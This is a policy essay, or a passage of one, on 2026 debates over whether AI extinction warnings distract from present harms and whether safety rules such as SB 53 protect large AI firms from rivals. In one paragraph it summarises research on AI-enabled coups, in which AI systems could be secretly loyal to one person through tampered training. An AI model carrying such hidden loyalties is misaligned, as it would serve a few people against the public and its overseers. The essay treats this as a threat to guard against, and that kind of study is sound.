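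AI Now has also tried to build its own audience. On October 19 it held the People's AI Assembly in New York with the media organization More Perfect Union. Speakers included former FTC chair Lina Khan, the writers Naomi Klein and Arundhati Roy, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centers. A month earlier, Mamdani had called the extinction warnings "incredibly alarming" but was not very specific about what the city could do, according to *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad* (Edwards, 2026). The warnings did not keep him from taking up AI Now's issues.

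### Looking for the distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best experimental test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It consisted of three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias or misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

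The extinction headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. But in the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third study.

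So a handful of headlines probably doesn't make people care less about biased software. But AI Now raised a broader question. Participants could rate every risk as serious without choosing between them, whereas an editor has one front page and a legislature can hold only a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

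For some of those questions, Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis by Grunewald from late 2023, which looked at what happened after extinction became a major news story that spring. Google searches for prominent critics and for AI ethics organizations mostly held steady or rose. In a simple statistical model, interest in extinction had no detectable effect on searches for most such topics, including AI Now. Searches for copyright were an exception, falling by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in interest in extinction. Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender, another critic, gained Twitter followers faster than before. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021.

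Grunewald worked in AI governance, leaned toward the safety camp, and considered each of these measures weak on its own. The search model leaves out most other factors that could affect two topics at once. Grants take months to arrange, so those made in August may reflect decisions from before the spring. Nobody knows what the same groups would have received if extinction had stayed out of the news.

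The only evidence on whether these warnings take up lawmakers' time comes from individual cases. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. At Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, though the organizers said other bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

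A case from October 2026 supports the critics better. After the September warnings, the speaker of New York's City Council called a rare hearing of the whole council and invited the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google. DSA Tech Action Working Group's *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), a guide to testifying from the Democratic Socialists of America, complained that this put the executives at the center of the debate over how to regulate their own technology. The group wanted the council to discuss facial recognition, electricity bills and prices set by surveillance. So one legislature does seem to have set its agenda in response to talk of extinction. Most of the companies do not seem to have welcomed the hearing, however, since according to New York City DSA's *Rally* (2026) only Meta agreed to send anyone without the threat of a subpoena.

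### Who is doing the warning?

A speaker who profits from a warning may still be right. AI Now's allies would find it hard to reject that principle, because the claim that catastrophe warnings are a distraction has corporate supporters too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also wanted people to concentrate on current problems instead of speculative ones, and Meta had an obvious interest in people worrying less about its models. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, counters that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Those are reasons to check what they say, but not evidence about how dangerous the systems are.

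Many of the people who warn of catastrophe have also broken with the AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying AI could cause human extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

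The next day OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three rejected this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the stated problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organization that tests AI models. OpenAI denied that the firings had to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but even by its account the three were not helping the company advertise.

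Critics can reply that someone who leaves a company may still believe its account of what it is building. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more selective in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He defends Coxon against false attacks and trusts the researcher's testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but treats some of the predictions as speculation outside Coxon's expertise. Marcus's approach is more useful than Ball's, because if an executive's warning is marketing and a warning from someone who quits in protest is marketing that the person has absorbed, then no warning could count against the claim that warnings are marketing.

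The two camps can also want the same thing. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* argues that private companies shouldn't have such power over the future because of the risk of many kinds of catastrophe. AI Now's demand that companies prove their products harmless before release would cover both a model that helps make weapons and one that discriminates against job applicants. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction claim, admit that some choices between the two concerns remain, since removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Agreeing that checks are needed also doesn't settle who would write them, which is why AI Now is most suspicious of regulation that the companies themselves propose.

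## Do AI safety rules protect the largest companies from rivals?

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule costs its rivals more. Alford (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that powerful firms try to capture regulation "in order to raise barriers to entry and build moats around their castles." AI safety rules could create such barriers by imposing costs that small firms cannot afford, or by restricting the open-weight models that compete with paid ones. The leading companies could also write the rules to suit themselves.

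In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that rules for new technologies are prone to capture because companies with money at stake can use them to keep competitors out. Metcalf lists general warning signs of capture and finds enough of them in AI safety to call the risk serious. Whether this prediction holds for a given rule depends largely on whom the rule covers.

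### A cost that does not shrink with the firm

Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs about the same however many customers its developer has. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer it covers $5 million a year (an invented figure).

| Annual revenue (invented) | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if the rule starts at $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% of revenue | nothing |
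| $10 billion | 0.05% of revenue | 0.05% of revenue |

If the rule covers everyone, the small firm probably closes, and the large one may come out ahead because it has one fewer rival. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this argument when Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory audits and other checks on November 30, 2026. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

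A threshold is a level of revenue, compute or capability above which a rule applies. It spares small firms the cost of the rule but creates a lesser problem for firms near it. A firm that reaches $500 million in revenue owes 1 percent of it, or $5 million. If it keeps a tenth of revenue as profit, it needs another $50 million in sales to recover that amount. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* cites studies finding that a disproportionate number of firms stay just below such thresholds. But an AI company whose sales double every year is unlikely to stop growing to save $5 million.

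The harder trade-off is between competition and safety. Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without selling a product. A revenue threshold would exempt it from safety rules, which helps competition, but a company with that much money could still build something dangerous.

### Models that nobody can recall

A revenue threshold helps open-weight models less. Developers that have released a model's weights cannot withdraw it if it proves dangerous or cut off people who misuse it, so a rule that requires them to do so effectively bans open release. Companies that sell access to closed models then lose their cheapest competitors.

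OpenAI has shown some interest in rules that would protect it from rivals. In March 2025 it told the White House that DeepSeek was "state-controlled", and recommended that the government consider banning models from DeepSeek and similar companies. It cited national security, which may be a sound reason, but a ban would also have removed a free alternative to OpenAI's products.

Lawmakers can write a rule that avoids this. An amendment to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, limited a developer's duty to be able to shut down a model to copies under its own control. This protected open release but left other copies without an off switch.

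### Licenses for the next model

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should require companies to get a license before building or releasing the most capable AI models. Days later, OpenAI said in *Governance of superintelligence* that developers should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It put existing systems below that threshold and warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar."

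In *Open (For Business)*, Widder and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI opposed licensing for models like the ones it was selling but supported it for stronger models that did not yet exist. Under such rules, a company in OpenAI's position could keep selling its current product without a license, while anyone hoping to overtake it would need one.

But OpenAI would have needed the permit too, probably before anyone else, since it was then in the lead. A regulator with no stake in the company might also start with the strongest models, because they can do the most damage. So the statement fits both self-interest and sincere concern. OpenAI's response when a legislature proposed binding rules for stronger models is better evidence of its motives.

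The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan opposed licensing on other grounds in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that the cost of training a capable model was falling, so a government would have to police more and more developers. People who meant harm would not apply for a license. They said licensing would also concentrate the market, so that one model's flaws would affect more people. They preferred to strengthen defenses against misuse.

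*Open (For Business)* supplies the reply that AI was already concentrated in 2023, when nobody needed a license, because few companies could afford the compute. Not requiring licenses would leave that barrier in place. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an unlicensed market would be open, but it doesn't show that adding licensing as a second barrier would be harmless. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers later got past much of the compute barrier. If Washington had required a license for every capable model in 2023, American companies might not have been able to use those developers' models.

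### What the companies did in California

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and hire outside auditors, and could have been sued over some failures. A startup that could not spend $100 million on one training run would have been little affected. Google, Meta and OpenAI could spend that much, and all three opposed the bill, as did the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic, after winning amendments, told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits likely outweighed its costs.

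California's SB 1047 would have protected small firms by covering only the largest and most expensive models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought this limit could give the public a false sense of security.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, whether or not it would have protected them from rivals. Their opposition is strong evidence against the idea that the largest companies welcome safety rules in general. It is weaker evidence against AI Now's position, because a company can also shape regulation to suit itself by helping to defeat a demanding rule and then supporting a mild one.

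SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, was much milder. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when they release it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a detailed safety framework and follow it. The law therefore exempts nearly all startups, and it exempts small frontier developers from its most demanding requirement. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion.

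Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying it would formalize what leading developers already did, so the company gave up little by endorsing it. OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted federal or European commitments. Its public policy agenda now supports state efforts to align around SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says those two states' laws also concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Alignment makes sense for a large company that would otherwise have to follow a different law in each state.

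AI companies and investors have spent heavily to oppose regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes what it calls a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a venture investor who co-founded the data company Palantir. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law. Meta put $20 million into its own California committee. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

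Few companies would pay that much to prevent rules they expected to profit from. The accusation that companies want safety rules to keep out rivals fits Anthropic better than it fits Meta or the investors, and it fits OpenAI only some of the time.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. Under the proposal, companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

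Under antitrust law, competitors who agree to hold back their products may be running a cartel, whatever their reasons. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bill in July with a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. At one stage senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

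An exemption for sharing information about threats would do little harm to competition, since a company that learns how hackers attacked a rival can protect its own systems without raising prices. An agreement on the pace of development could do more, because if every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In his essay, Amodei promised time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

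It is also unclear whether companies need a special exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors about this, and one of the answers it offered them was that existing law can already recognize genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation.

OpenAI's proposals leaned more on standards. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, called for international standards led by the United States, with common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. Elsewhere OpenAI promised to develop standards with other leading developers "with or without government support". Private standards can become barriers without any change in the law if customers or insurers start to insist on them. OpenAI had also published a blueprint for federal legislation in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance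 of Frontier AI* found that the blueprint set out preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, much more fully than its thresholds or methods of measurement. A company that hopes to replace strict state laws might well choose that emphasis.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, is the best example of a company writing the rules. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the models, but the developer could pay them.

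In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. AI Now had made a similar complaint about audits in 2023. The draft would also have overridden state safety laws and barred the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

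Sacks attacked the same draft as too broad. The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of California's threshold, and Sacks predicted that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Both complaints could be right, because a rule can burden small firms with paperwork while doing little to stop a large one from releasing a dangerous model. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies each year unless lawmakers raise it.

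By the end of November the companies were asking for more than permission to coordinate. On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the use of AI to build better AI. VandeHei and Allen report that the plan would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training or releases. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while saying that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global agreement to keep humans in control.

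A binding law would answer part of the antitrust objection, because companies that obey the same statute have not made a private deal. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks and that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. These delays held back the companies' own work, which an endorsement alone would not do. Who would gain from the law still depends on details such as whether the pause would bind companies that are trying to catch up.

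### One diagnosis, opposite remedies

Several critics suspect that leading AI companies are using safety to escape competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) make the anti-monopoly objection in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

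These critics disagree about what to do. Hanley and Rao want to structure safety talks between the companies until Washington provides real leadership. Sacks wants any rules to apply only to true frontier companies, and Lonsdale has paid for a campaign against state laws. AI Now wants stricter rules than the companies propose, along with antitrust enforcement.

Venture funds gain when startups can enter a market cheaply, but they also gain when Google or Amazon buys one of those startups at a high price. A fund can therefore oppose costly safety rules in the name of competition without wanting the merger controls that would keep those startups independent.

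Some safety researchers also treat concentrated power as a danger in itself. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued that advanced AI could let a few people seize a country. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, but AI systems could replace them. These systems might be openly loyal to one person, or secretly loyal if someone tampered with their training. A small group might also have exclusive access to the strongest systems. The paper's proposed safeguards include audits for hidden loyalties and giving several independent bodies access to powerful systems.

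Forethought's work weakens the claim that the AI safety field ignores who holds power. Its researchers worry more about a future seizure of the state than about Google's position in cloud computing, but their recommendations would make it harder for one company to control the best models alone. A safety policy that gave all frontier development to two trusted companies would fail by Forethought's standards as well as AI Now's.

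### Would AI Now's own rule raise a moat?

AI Now wants companies to prove their products harmless before release, which could cost them far more than anything in SB 53. Medicine has a similar rule, and although small firms discover many new drugs, they often sell the drug or the whole company to a larger firm that can pay for the trials. AI Now complained in 2023 that AI startups were competing to be bought by larger companies, and its own rule could push more of them to sell.

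Antitrust enforcement can address part of this problem. Regulators can block the purchase of a startup, stop a cloud company from favoring its own models, or break up a company that owns both the servers and the models running on them. These measures would make it easier for a new company to survive, but they wouldn't lower the cost of safety testing. A startup with $10 million in revenue and a $5 million testing bill would still spend half its revenue on testing, no matter how many large companies it competed with.

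A size threshold would spare small companies the burden of proving their products safe, but AI Now can't use one everywhere. A small company's hiring software can discriminate against as many applicants as a large company's if enough employers buy it. It would work better to base the requirements on the product's use, with heavy testing for software that screens job applicants or controls weapons and very little for a program that suggests recipes. Governments could also pay to test small firms' products. Bright-line bans on particular uses, which AI Now prefers to audits, would cost startups even less because they could comply without hiring anyone to document their compliance.

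AI Now could also accept that safety rules may leave fewer companies in the market. It wants the public to control what AI companies may do, so it might prefer fewer companies with safer products to many startups that nobody has checked. That position is defensible, but Amodei could take it too. AI Now would then have to object to who writes and enforces the rules rather than to their effect on small firms.
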